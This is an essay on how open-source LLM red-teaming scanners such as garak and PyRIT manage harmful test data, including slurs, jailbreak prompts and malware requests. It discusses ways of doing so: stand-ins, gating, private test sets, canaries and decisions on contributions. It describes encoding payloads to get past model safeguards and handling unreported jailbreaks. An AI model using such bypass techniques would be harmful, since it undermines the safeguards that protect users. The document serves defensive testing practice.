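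A milder word usually cannot replace a slur in garak's probe, because developers train models to avoid ethnic slurs more strictly than ordinary insults. If a model refuses to complete "idiot", it will probably refuse to complete a slur too, but if it completes "idiot", the tester learns almost nothing about how it handles slurs. An invented insult such as "cragling" would not work either, because the model has never learned that it is offensive.

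The case for slurs is weaker in PyRIT's encoding test, which includes them in its default payloads. A harmless word is enough to test whether the model can decode a message, although testing whether encoding gets past a safeguard requires a word the model normally avoids.

Even testing with a slur does not always show whether encoding gets past a model's safeguards. In Microsoft's documented sample run, GPT-4o also repeated the text in the single attempt without encoding. The 90 per cent success rate for encoded text is therefore not evidence of a bypass, because the model may have had no safeguard against repeating that text. A tester should first try the word several times in plain text, and continue with encoded versions only if the model usually refuses.

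PyRIT lets users choose a dataset by name, so its maintainers could keep only the snippets of web code as default payloads and make the slurs optional. Users who need the slurs could still select them, and new users would not send abusive words to a model by accident. garak already stores its slur prompts in separate data files, which helps its maintainers a little. They can repair the probe's code without opening those files, and can test most changes with a dummy generator and a few harmless words.

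Both projects' slur tests check only for listed words, so they can miss other abuse. If the bakery's chatbot told a customer "people like you should shop somewhere else", it would insult her without using a listed word. The bakery would need a classifier or a human reader to catch that reply, but could test for it without storing any slurs.

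## Ways to test for harm without shipping harmful data

A maintainer who keeps slurs, malware or weapons questions out of a scanner may still want to test whether a model would write slurs or malware, or answer questions about weapons. Several techniques allow this while leaving some or all of the harmful text out of the download, but most make the test less accurate, harder to repeat, or both.

### Stand-ins

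A stand-in is harmless test data that triggers the same check as harmful data would. The best-known example is the EICAR file, which antivirus researchers created in the early 1990s. It is a string of 68 ordinary characters that most antivirus makers have agreed to flag as if it were a virus, so people can test their software without a real one. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to the office dustbin to check the smoke detector. A helpdesk worker can read the string over the telephone to a caller, who can type it into a file to see whether the antivirus software reacts.

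garak has a probe that tries to make an application output the EICAR string. Two similar probes use GTphish, a test string for phishing filters, and GTUBE, which Apache SpamAssassin's *The GTUBE* offers for checking spam filters. If a string comes through, the application probably isn't checking its output for that kind of content. All three probes are off by default, and the EICAR one only makes sense for an application that is supposed to scan for viruses.

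A pass is harder to interpret. garak looks for the exact EICAR string, so a chatbot with no filter will still pass if its model gets one of the 68 characters wrong, or recognises the string and declines to print it. The tester can check whether the filter catches the string by sending it to the filter directly.

Antivirus reviewers have often expected too much of the EICAR test file. AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from an industry body that sets testing standards, explains that the file shows only that a product is installed and active, not that it detects any real virus. Some reviewers altered the file to see how well products coped, but a product has no reason to flag a harmless file that no longer matches the agreed string. Others used a program that simulated viruses, and antivirus makers had to start detecting its harmless files to avoid losing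 marks. A popular LLM scanner could similarly push developers to block harmless text.

Attackers can also exploit harmless stand-ins for malware. One computer worm began with the EICAR string, and many antivirus products at first reported it as the harmless test file. In 2003 EICAR and the antivirus industry tightened the test file's definition so that only blank space may follow the string and the file may not exceed 128 characters.

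Harmless stand-ins can test filters that look for an agreed string, but they can't test whether a model refuses harmful requests, because a model refuses a request based on its meaning. Developers could train their models to refuse an agreed harmless phrase, but a test with that phrase would only show that they had trained the models to refuse it.

### Separate payload files

garak has stored payloads apart from probes since version 0.10.0, according to the changelog that Safety CLI reproduces. garak's *payloads* lists 17 payload files that come with the program, with contents ranging from ordinary text to malicious code and English slurs. If users put a file of the same name in their own data folder, garak uses theirs instead.

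Separating payloads from probes lets a project publish a probe with a harmless default payload and leave users to add a harmful one if they need it, though separation doesn't withhold anything by itself, as the slurs show.

Anyone can run such a probe, but they need the same payload file to reproduce someone else's result. Two testers may report different failure rates for the same probe if one has replaced a file. Version 0.10.0 also added information about payloads to garak's reports, which should make a replaced file easier to notice. A tester who can't share a payload file can publish its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the contents, so others can check whether they have the same file.

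The detector must also match the payload. If a tester replaces a list of slurs with malicious code but keeps the slur detector, a chatbot could write the code every time and still pass. Each garak payload file therefore includes a suggested detector.

### Fetching datasets during the scan

Microsoft's *Loading Built-in Datasets* lists more than 60 datasets for PyRIT, some stored with the program and others downloaded on request. Microsoft's *Contributing Datasets to PyRIT* recommends downloading a dataset if it is large, changes often or has a licence that limits redistribution.

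These reasons are unrelated to harm, and downloading the text does little to reduce harm because the text still ends up on the user's machine. However, the project itself no longer distributes the text, and if the dataset's owner deletes a dangerous item, new users may never receive it.

The way a scanner fetches its test data determines whether users still receive a dangerous item after the dataset's owners delete it. In Microsoft's PyRIT, the function `pyrit.datasets.fetch_harmbench_dataset` downloads a fixed version of HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and saves a copy by default. This keeps results comparable, but the function would keep fetching an item that HarmBench's owners had deleted from the current version. A function that always fetched the latest version would drop the item, but a model's failure rate might then change only because the dataset had changed.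 If the host removes the file, new users can't run the test, while earlier users still have their saved copies.

### Generating prompts during the scan

A scanner can also have a model write the harmful prompts when the user starts a scan. Almost all of the harmful-content tests in Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* work this way, and they need a model on the company's own servers. (promptfoo also has tests that use ready-made research datasets.)

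According to promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, the scanner gets prompts by sending the application's purpose, the test settings and the user's e-mail address to promptfoo's servers. If those servers also grade the results, they receive each prompt, the chatbot's reply and the grading criteria. Users can switch off remote generation, but they then lose the tests that depend on it. The company also offers an enterprise version that runs entirely on the customer's network.

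Run-time generation still produces harmful text. A company runs a model that writes harmful requests on demand and sends them to the user's machine. People who copy the public code get no stored prompts, and the company can refuse to serve users who seem to be misusing the service. But outsiders can't inspect the generator, and they can't repeat an old test if the company has changed or withdrawn the generator.

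RAMPART, a Microsoft framework for testing AI agents, lets users choose the model that writes the attacks. The user gives this model a persona and an instruction, and it writes ten payloads by default, according to Microsoft's *API Reference*. RAMPART can then translate these or turn them into PDF files, and it keeps the originals, for a total of 20. The user can set a seed, a number that controls the model's random choices, to get the same payloads again, but this can only work while the provider still offers the same version of the model.

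RAMPART can save the payloads to disk so that tests can be repeated, but this also creates a collection of harmful text. If a team uploads the folder to a public repository, it publishes that text.

Using a model to generate test prompts can also leave gaps in the results. The attacking model may refuse to write the worst prompts, or the target's provider may reject them. Derczynski and colleagues could not get full results from Cohere's models because the company's API rejected the toxic prompts that garak's generator had written. If a scanner ignores rejected prompts, it tests the model only on the milder ones, and if it counts them as passes, it credits the model for the provider's filtering. It is better to report rejections separately.

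### Encoding and redaction

A project can encode harmful text, for example in Base64, which turns it into letters, digits and a few symbols. Contributors then won't read a slur by accident, and antivirus software is less likely to delete a file of malware samples. However, anyone who wants the original text can decode it in seconds.

Even the protection from file scanners is limited. EICAR supplies its test file in a zip archive, and also in a zip within a zip, to test how deeply antivirus programs look inside archives. Good programs find the single-zipped file and may find the double-zipped one.

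Encoding also makes contributions harder to review. A maintainer who sees only random-looking characters might approve something she would have rejected in plain text, so she should decode every file before accepting it. Encryption protects the text better, but only from people without the key. If the project includes the key so that the scanner can run automatically, encryption is no more secure than Base64.

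Redaction removes the harmful part of a prompt. garak's slur test does this by cutting the slur short, but the detector still needs the whole word to recognise it in a reply. A project could instead store a hash of each slur. The detector would then hash every word of the reply and look for a match. This would hide the slurs from anyone who opened the file, though someone could recover most of them by hashing every entry in a slang dictionary.

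Other tests could leave a blank for the user to fill in. If the user forgets, the model will probably ask what is missing, and a poorly designed detector may count that question as a refusal. Readers can also guess some redacted words from context.

### Gated datasets and private test sets

A gated dataset is available only to people who identify themselves or accept conditions. Antivirus researchers have long shared real malware in a similar way. EICAR advises them to send encrypted samples to colleagues they know and trust, and to politely decline requests from strangers. AMTSO adds that established testers get samples through contracts and membership of professional groups, but that newcomers lack these connections.

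The protection that gated access provides depends on how applications are checked. A form that automatically approves everyone will not stop someone who gives a false name. Manual checks are stricter, but they take up volunteers' time, and an approved user can still leak the file.

The owner of a private test set keeps the prompts and runs the test for others. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, does this with AILuminate, which covers 12 hazard categories. MLCommons has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for each language. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed so that some could be public and the rest private.

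MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes a demo test that developers can run themselves, with 1,200 prompts and an open-source evaluator. The official test uses secret prompts and a private evaluator. Developers may publish official results under the MLCommons name, but not results from the demo or the online practice test.

AILuminate's split protects the official score, but half of the prompts are still public. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes a similar split for the company's benchmark on national security and public safety, with 500 of more than 1,010 prompts in a public dataset. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers misuse of chemistry and biology, among other subjects, and the company keeps all its benchmark items private. Withholding prompts also keeps them from criminals, but both companies say they do it to keep the prompts out of training data.

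If a tester sends a private test set to a hosted model, the provider receives all the prompts and could save them. Google DeepMind is trying to prevent this with a double-blind test of one Gemini Flash Lite model, according to a summary in Collab365's *Google tests model benchmarks without revealing questions*. The test uses confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of the hardware, so that the provider can't see the prompts and the testers can't copy the model. This is only a pilot, and a volunteer project would probably struggle to arrange anything similar.

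### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique random code that a project puts in its test files. Developers who collect training data can search for the code and exclude any document that contains it. The test data stays public, so a canary doesn't stop people from reading or misusing it. CodeSOTA's *Every lab quotes the same benchmarks. How many can you train on?* puts canary-protected and access-controlled tests in the same group, because people can still download both.

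A canary can also show that a developer did not exclude the data. Suppose the code has 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. A tester gives the model the first 16 and asks for the rest. The chance of guessing them is about 1 in 18 quintillion, so a correct answer means the code was almost certainly in the training data. However, the model may have learned the code from a web page that quoted it, not from the test itself.

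A wrong answer proves very little, because the model may have seen the canary too few times to memorise it, or the developer may have deleted the canary and kept the prompts. The canary may also be missing from copies of the dataset. Microsoft's example of a PyRIT loader builds each prompt from two columns of a downloaded table, so the prompts would not include a canary stored elsewhere in the table. It is safer to attach the canary to every prompt and remove it just before sending the prompt to the model.

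### When a pass means the model has seen the test

A public test becomes stale when developers train their models on its prompts or on very similar ones. A model may then pass only because it is familiar with the test. In 2024, Derczynski and colleagues already called the conversations behind garak's attack generator "somewhat stale".

More recent results are ambiguous. AVID (2026), the AI Vulnerability Database, reports that Google's gemma-3n-E4B-it and Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct each passed garak's public slur test on all 256 attempts. If the attempts were independent, each model's true failure rate on these prompts is probably below about 1.2 per cent. But the scores can't show whether the developers taught their models to avoid slurs in general or the models saw these particular prompts in training. Because both scores are perfect, the test also can't show which model is safer.

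MLCommons now treats replacing stale benchmark prompts as routine maintenance. This requires a measure of each prompt's quality, to detect the stale ones, and a reserve of prompts to replace them (MLCommons, 2026). A scanner project could do the same on a smaller scale if it kept the reserve out of its public repository.

Public prompts are still widely used, however. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with one the company developed itself. A developer could raise a model's scores on the public four by training on them, so a large improvement on those alone would be weak evidence that the model is safer.

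A tester can check whether a model is familiar with the public prompts by writing new ones of the same kind. Suppose the model fails on 2 per cent of 500 public prompts and 11 per cent of 500 new ones. The difference of 9 percentage points has a margin of error of about 3, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the new prompts might be harder. To check, the tester can send both sets to an older model that predates the public prompts. If the older model fails about equally often on both sets, familiarity is the more likely explanation.

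AILuminate is well suited to comparing a model's scores on public and private prompts because both sets come from the same suppliers. If the same evaluator scores both sets, a model that does much better on the public one has probably trained on it.

Training on a public test can make a model safer. A model that has learned to refuse 500 published requests may also refuse similar ones. But its score on those 500 is not a reliable estimate of how it will handle requests it has never seen.

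### The techniques compared

| Technique | What it withholds | Who can repeat the test | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | All of the harmful text | Anyone | A filter may catch the stand-in and miss real harm |
| Separate payload file | Whatever the project leaves out of its own files | Anyone with the same payload file | Testers use different files, or a detector that doesn't match |
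| Fetching during the scan | Only the project's own copy | Anyone, while the host keeps the file | The host changes or removes the dataset |
| Generating during the scan | Stored prompts | Anyone with the same generator, but often with different prompts | The generator changes or refuses to write prompts |
| Encoding | Nothing from a user who decodes it | Anyone | Maintainers approve text they haven't read |
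| Redaction | The most harmful words | Anyone who can fill the gaps | Readers guess the words, or a tester leaves a blank |
| Gated dataset | The text, from people without approval | Approved users | Someone leaks it, or the gate excludes honest testers |
| Private test set | The prompts, from the public | The owner | Outsiders can't check the prompts, and a provider may record them |
| Canary string | The prompts, from training data, if developers cooperate | Anyone | Developers ignore the string, or copies lose it |

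### One test in four forms

Suppose a scanner tests whether the bakery's chatbot will write phishing e-mails. It ships with 40 requests, each with a detailed story about a bank and its customers, and counts how often the chatbot complies. The maintainers want to stop distributing the requests because a fraudster could use the stories.

They could replace all 40 with a request to output the GTphish string. The test would then measure whether a phishing filter checks the chatbot's output, and no longer whether the model will help with fraud. A chatbot without a filter could fail even if it always refuses to write phishing e-mails, while one whose filter recognises only GTphish would pass and might still write them.

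Another option is to keep the test's attack wrappers and change the default payload to a request for the plum-cake recipe. This tests whether a wrapper can make the chatbot break the bakery's rule. The same wrapper might not overcome the model's training against fraud, so the result doesn't show whether the chatbot would help with phishing. Users who need to test that can put their own phishing requests in a private payload file.

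A second model could instead write 40 new phishing requests for each scan, which would still measure compliance with phishing requests. If the chatbot fails 6 times in one scan and 11 in the next, the difference is 12.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points, so it may well be due to chance. To compare two chatbots, the tester should save one set of prompts and send it to both.

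Finally, an outside organisation could keep a private set of 40 requests and tell the bakery only how many succeeded. This would measure the same behaviour as the original test and allow a fair comparison between chatbots. The organisation would have to write new requests, because the original 40 are still in old releases of the scanner. The bakery would also find the problem harder to fix without knowing which requests had worked.

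The generated requests are probably the most useful for the bakery, because its staff can read the successful ones and adjust the chatbot. A buyer choosing between several companies' chatbots would learn more from the private set.

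## How projects and hosting sites decide what to accept

New test data for a scanner has to be acceptable to both the project's maintainers and the sites that host the project's files. garak, PyRIT, promptfoo and Augustus all keep their code on GitHub, and scanners fetch many of their larger datasets from Hugging Face.

### The scanners' own rules

Anyone can propose an attack for garak. Under NVIDIA's *Contributing to garak*, contributors copy the code, write the probe and its tests, and send a pull request, a public request to merge their changes. They must explain what the probe adds and, if they didn't create the material in it, where that material came from. They must also sign off each change by name, and the code must pass every test. The maintainers review almost all pull requests and may edit them before merging.

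The guide has no rule about unpublished attacks or offensive content, and the normal procedure makes an embargo difficult. NVIDIA develops garak in the open, and the maintainers ask in the FAQ that anyone who wants the scanner to cover a new vulnerability open a public issue ticket with example prompts. Anyone who has found an unreported jailbreak should contact the maintainers privately instead.

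NVIDIA limits garak's scope, describing it as "a security toolkit rather than a content safety or bias toolkit", concerned primarily with the security of language models and dialogue systems. Yet garak includes several probes that look like tests of content safety. In December 2024, NVIDIA's README listed probes for completing slurs, continuing toxic text (RealToxicityPrompts), questions a responsible model should not answer, and the Language Model Risk Cards, which include another slur test. AVID's 2026 results show that people still use the slur-completion probe.

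The probes fit the scope statement if an application's builder has forbidden abusive language, because getting the chatbot to produce it then violates the builder's policy. The word "primarily" in the statement also leaves room for exceptions. But the slur-completion probe tests what a model has learned more than it tests the model's security. These probes may simply be older than the statement.

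A contributor therefore can't tell from garak's scope whether the maintainers would accept another slur list. The scope also doesn't set an ethical limit, since a jailbreak that extracts weapons instructions from a model is clearly a security matter, so it falls within scope.

The maintainers do not seem to have argued much in public about adding these probes. Leon Derczynski, garak's lead author, opened a ticket for each of them. According to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / leondz/garak issues and pull requests*, the tickets for slur completion and the Risk Cards closed after one comment each, and the one for RealToxicityPrompts closed after three. The maintainers may have discussed them elsewhere, but all of them became probes. Only a subset of RealToxicityPrompts was included because, according to the README, the full test would take too long to run, not because of concerns about harm.

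Microsoft accepts a broader range of material in PyRIT, including jailbreak templates, benchmarks of harmful requests, and system prompts for the models that carry out attacks. It calls PyRIT a flexible framework that "doesn't dictate what you should test". On another page for contributors, Microsoft uses a request for petrol-bomb instructions as its example prompt and describes PyRIT as a good place for a library of things to check for.

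Most contributors to PyRIT must sign an agreement declaring that they have the right to let Microsoft use their work. A contributor can truthfully sign this for prompts she wrote herself, but her signature gives Microsoft no rights over prompts she copied from strangers on a forum. It also doesn't show that people named in the data consented.

promptfoo generates most of its attacks, so its maintainers mainly decide which kinds of test to offer. Promptfoo lists 157 plugins, its name for these tests, in categories that include "trust and safety" as well as security. It therefore openly covers the kind of content that garak's scope statement excludes.

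Promptfoo's *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers flaws in the company's own software and services, not jailbreaks for other companies' models. It also warns that the command-line tool runs code from a user's configuration without isolating it from the rest of the computer, so a test file from a stranger can harm the tester as well as the target. This is another reason to ask where test data came from.

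In the *Augustus* README, Praetorian says that users must have permission to test a system and should run the Risk Cards probe, which contains profane and offensive language, only in authorised environments. It also warns that results may contain harmful content. Praetorian asks people to report security issues through GitHub Issues, which anyone can read, so someone reporting an unfixed flaw should use the ticket only to ask for a private contact.

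### GitHub and exploit code

GitHub's current rules on exploit code follow a dispute in March 2021. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had disclosed a set of flaws called ProxyLogon in its Exchange e-mail software and released patches. Chinese state-sponsored hackers were already using the flaws to break into servers. A week after the disclosure, a researcher worked out an exploit from the patches and uploaded it to GitHub. It was taken down six hours later. The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021) attributed the removal to Microsoft's security team, but according to The Hacker News (2021), GitHub said it had itself removed the code under its acceptable use policies.

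The removal may have protected some unpatched servers. But the exploit was still available elsewhere, and GitHub later let the researcher and others upload it again. Many security specialists were angry, and some accused Microsoft of using its control of GitHub to remove an exploit for a Microsoft product.

GitHub's *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (April 2021) proposed to ban actively harmful content but welcome "at-rest" code that supports research. According to The Record, the draft would also have let GitHub restrict legitimate research code that attackers were abusing. One critic asked what this would mean for Metasploit, since attackers use its code all the time.

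GitHub changed the draft in response. Its *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (June 2021) explicitly permits dual-use research, which can help both attackers and defenders. GitHub assumes that people who publish such research mean well, and users can appeal if GitHub restricts their work.

GitHub now restricts dual-use content only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when an ongoing attack uses GitHub to distribute the harmful code. In those cases, it usually puts the content behind a login and removes it only as a last resort. Restrictions are temporary where feasible, and GitHub does not try to purge every copy. Under this rule, GitHub's removal of the ProxyLogon exploit would be hard to justify unless attackers were fetching it directly from GitHub, and even then GitHub would normally try requiring a login first.

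The rule gives scanner projects a lot of freedom, but GitHub wrote it with ordinary exploits in mind. It prohibits direct support for unlawful attacks that cause "technical harms", which it defines as overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service and data loss. A jailbreak that helps someone write fraudulent e-mails may cause none of these. GitHub also justifies hosting attacks by their net benefit to "the security community", which leaves out the people who might receive the e-mails.

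GitHub recommends that projects describe potentially harmful content in the README or in comments, and name a contact for complaints in SECURITY.md. A scanner's maintainers can easily do both. GitHub is less willing to accept research in npm, its registry of JavaScript packages, which it considers a place for installing and running code. People can install promptfoo from npm, so its maintainers have more reason to worry about an attack stored in the npm package than about one in the GitHub repository.

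### Hugging Face's content rules

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* define content to include code and data, so the company's content policy applies to the datasets that scanners fetch. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* quotes a passage saying that restricted content may include hate speech, sexual content involving minors, other people's private information published without their explicit permission, and material that infringes copyright. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes another restriction, on content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code".

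Some of these restrictions are easier to apply to test data than others. A file of real customers' addresses plainly breaks the privacy rule. A list of slurs for testing does not promote hatred, although someone who comes across it without an explanation might report it. The restriction on malicious code is the hardest to interpret. Read literally, it could cover prompts that ask a model to write malware, such as those garak's malware probe sends, but Hugging Face probably aimed it at people who spread malware.

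Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* also records a duty, apparently only for Australian users, to minimise the risk that an upload helps someone generate child abuse material or pro-terror material. A universal jailbreak might help with both, so an Australian contributor has reason to be careful about uploading one.

Hugging Face has some discretion in cases that its listed categories do not cover. In a passage quoted in ConductAtlas' *Broad Discretionary Moderation for Evolving ML Content*, it calls consent a core value in such decisions. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) explains that this includes consent to what users see and to how content represents people. It also says that the company prefers users and owners to settle disputes together, and intervenes only when necessary. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter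 #3* adds that the company considers where a model or dataset came from, how its developers handle it, and how people have used it. A slur list with a clear source, a stated purpose and a warning should therefore be safer from removal than the same words in an unlabelled file.

Owners can also gate a dataset. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* explains that users must then share their contact details and accept the owner's terms, and that the owner can download a list of who requested access. Hugging Face approves every request automatically unless the owner switches to manual review. A gate with automatic approval is good enough for a slur list, because it stops people from opening the file by accident, but not for anything that could help someone make a weapon.

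Material that one site bans may move to another. When Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, decided to ban models of real people, its users organised on Discord to save the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face and expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). If regulators approve the deal, NVIDIA, which maintains garak, will also own a site from which garak and other scanners fetch test data.

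According to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*, NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang has promised to keep Hugging Face open to the entire AI ecosystem and to improve its safety and model evaluation. He also promised that the site would support every developer's models and would not require NVIDIA's chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) suggests that rival chip makers may still be less willing to rely on the site.

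These promises leave unclear what NVIDIA would do about a dataset of jailbreaks that work on its own models. NVIDIA would have the same conflict of interest that Microsoft had over ProxyLogon, and might attract the same suspicion even if it removed the dataset for a good reason. It could reduce suspicion by publishing its reasons for each removal and letting someone outside the company hear appeals. Maintainers of other scanners could protect themselves by keeping a second copy of any dataset whose licence allows copying.

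### Why an open-source licence can't prevent misuse

Apache 2.0, the licence for garak and Augustus, lets anyone use, change and redistribute the software for any purpose. Its conditions mostly concern copyright notices and patents, so using garak to attack a bank may be a crime but does not break the licence. The MIT licence for PyRIT and promptfoo is just as permissive. Praetorian's instruction to test only with permission is therefore a warning, not a licence condition.

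A project could add a ban on misuse to its licence, but the licence would then no longer be open source in the usual sense. The Open Source Definition, a widely accepted standard, does not allow a licence to exclude particular people or fields of work. The ban also would not affect earlier releases under Apache 2.0, because that licence grants its rights irrevocably.

Some AI developers use licences that list forbidden uses, such as the Responsible AI Licences. Supporters argue that these set clear expectations and give the owner grounds to ask a host to remove a misused copy. Critics reply that criminals ignore licences, while cautious companies avoid software whose licence bans are vague. The JSON licence, which requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil", is an extreme example. The Apache Software Foundation eventually barred its projects from including software under that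 licence.

The critics have the better argument about scanners. A licence that bans generating malware or hateful text would forbid much of what scanners do on purpose. It would need an exception for testing, and an attacker could claim to be a tester. The owner might also be unable to act against someone who copied a single short prompt, because copyright may not protect it. Restrictions make more sense for a gated dataset, whose owner has a record of who accepted them. Maintainers can keep such a dataset separate from the open-source code and let approved users fetch it.

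### A decision procedure for new test data

The procedure below is a synthesis of these rules and the considerations in earlier sections. No project appears to use it in this form.

| Step | What the maintainers ask | What they do if there is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Can maintainers, hosts and users lawfully store, share and run it? | Reject it |
| Provenance | Who wrote it, whose details does it contain, and which licence covers it? | Reject it unless the contributor can resolve the problem |
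| Novelty | How much does it add to what attackers can already find easily? | Apply the remaining steps more strictly if it adds a lot |
| Reporting | If it is an attack, do the affected providers know, and has any embargo ended? | Keep it out of public code and tickets until then |
| Severity | What is the worst likely misuse of the whole set, and would a fix prevent it? | Withhold it if serious harm would remain likely |
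| Stand-in | Would harmless data test the same behaviour? | Use the harmless data |
| Form of release | Who needs it, and how few other people can receive it? | Make it optional, gate it or keep it private |

Maintainers should ask for a description of contributed test data before they accept the file, because possessing some material is a crime. A problem with the data's legality or provenance is enough reason to reject it, however useful it would be. If maintainers are unsure how severe the misuse could be, they should wait before accepting the data.

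Maintainers depend on contributors to answer honestly. They can ask for the dates of a contributor's reports and any replies, but an honest contributor may have received no reply. Maintainers also need some expertise to judge severity, and should turn down submissions on a dangerous subject that none of them understands.

### Five cases

Suppose a contributor offers a jailbreak that people have shared online for two years. Nobody knows who wrote it, but she can link to the earliest copy she found, and she has replaced the payload with a harmless request. Because the prompt is already public, including it gives attackers little they don't have. The maintainers should still test it on the most capable current models. If it produces nothing serious, they can include it in the default scan. If it gets dangerous help from a new model, they should tell that model's provider before they promote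 the prompt in a release.

Another contributor has found a new jailbreak and told nobody. The scanner's existing probes succeed at most 5% of the time on the affected model, while her prompt succeeds 60% of the time, so publishing it would give attackers a much better method. The maintainers should ask her to report it and should not accept the prompt yet. If she has already put it in a pull request, closing the request will leave the text visible, so she should remove what she can and send the prompt to every affected provider the same day. Once any embargo has ended, the maintainers can consider how severe the jailbreak is and decide whether to publish the prompt or only code that runs a prompt the user supplies.

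A list of slurs is usually lawful to distribute for testing, and the words are already public. The contributor should say where the list came from and whether its source allows copying. There is no attack to report, and the list is unlikely to teach anyone to do harm. The maintainers' decision depends mostly on whether the test needs real slurs. A decoding test can use a harmless word instead, but a slur-completion test does need them, and the maintainers can put them in a separate file with a warning and leave the probe off by default. garak's maintainers could also decline the list as out of scope, but they would then have to explain why their existing slur probe is different.

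Next, a virologist offers 50 expert questions about making a pathogen more dangerous, with answers. Export controls may apply, and her employer may own the work. Even if each fact is public, the selection and the checked answers would be new, and no provider could fix the problem. An open-source project should privately decline to receive the file, without describing it. Removing the answers or adding an automatic gate would not make the set safe enough to publish. She could offer the set to an organisation that runs private biology tests. The scanner could still include milder questions that several experts had checked.

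Finally, the bakery offers 4,000 real conversations between customers and its chatbot. The customers wrote their own messages and may have included private details. If they did not agree to publication, the bakery cannot honestly claim the right to share everything, and Hugging Face could remove the dataset for breaching their privacy. The maintainers should reject the logs without asking for a sample.

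The bakery can still contribute what it learned from them. Its staff might find 30 conversations in which someone got the plum-cake recipe out of the chatbot. They could write 30 new prompts that use the same methods with invented customers, and check that no detail points to a real person. If one of the methods is a new jailbreak that also works on other companies' chatbots, the bakery should report it to the providers before sending that prompt to the scanner project.
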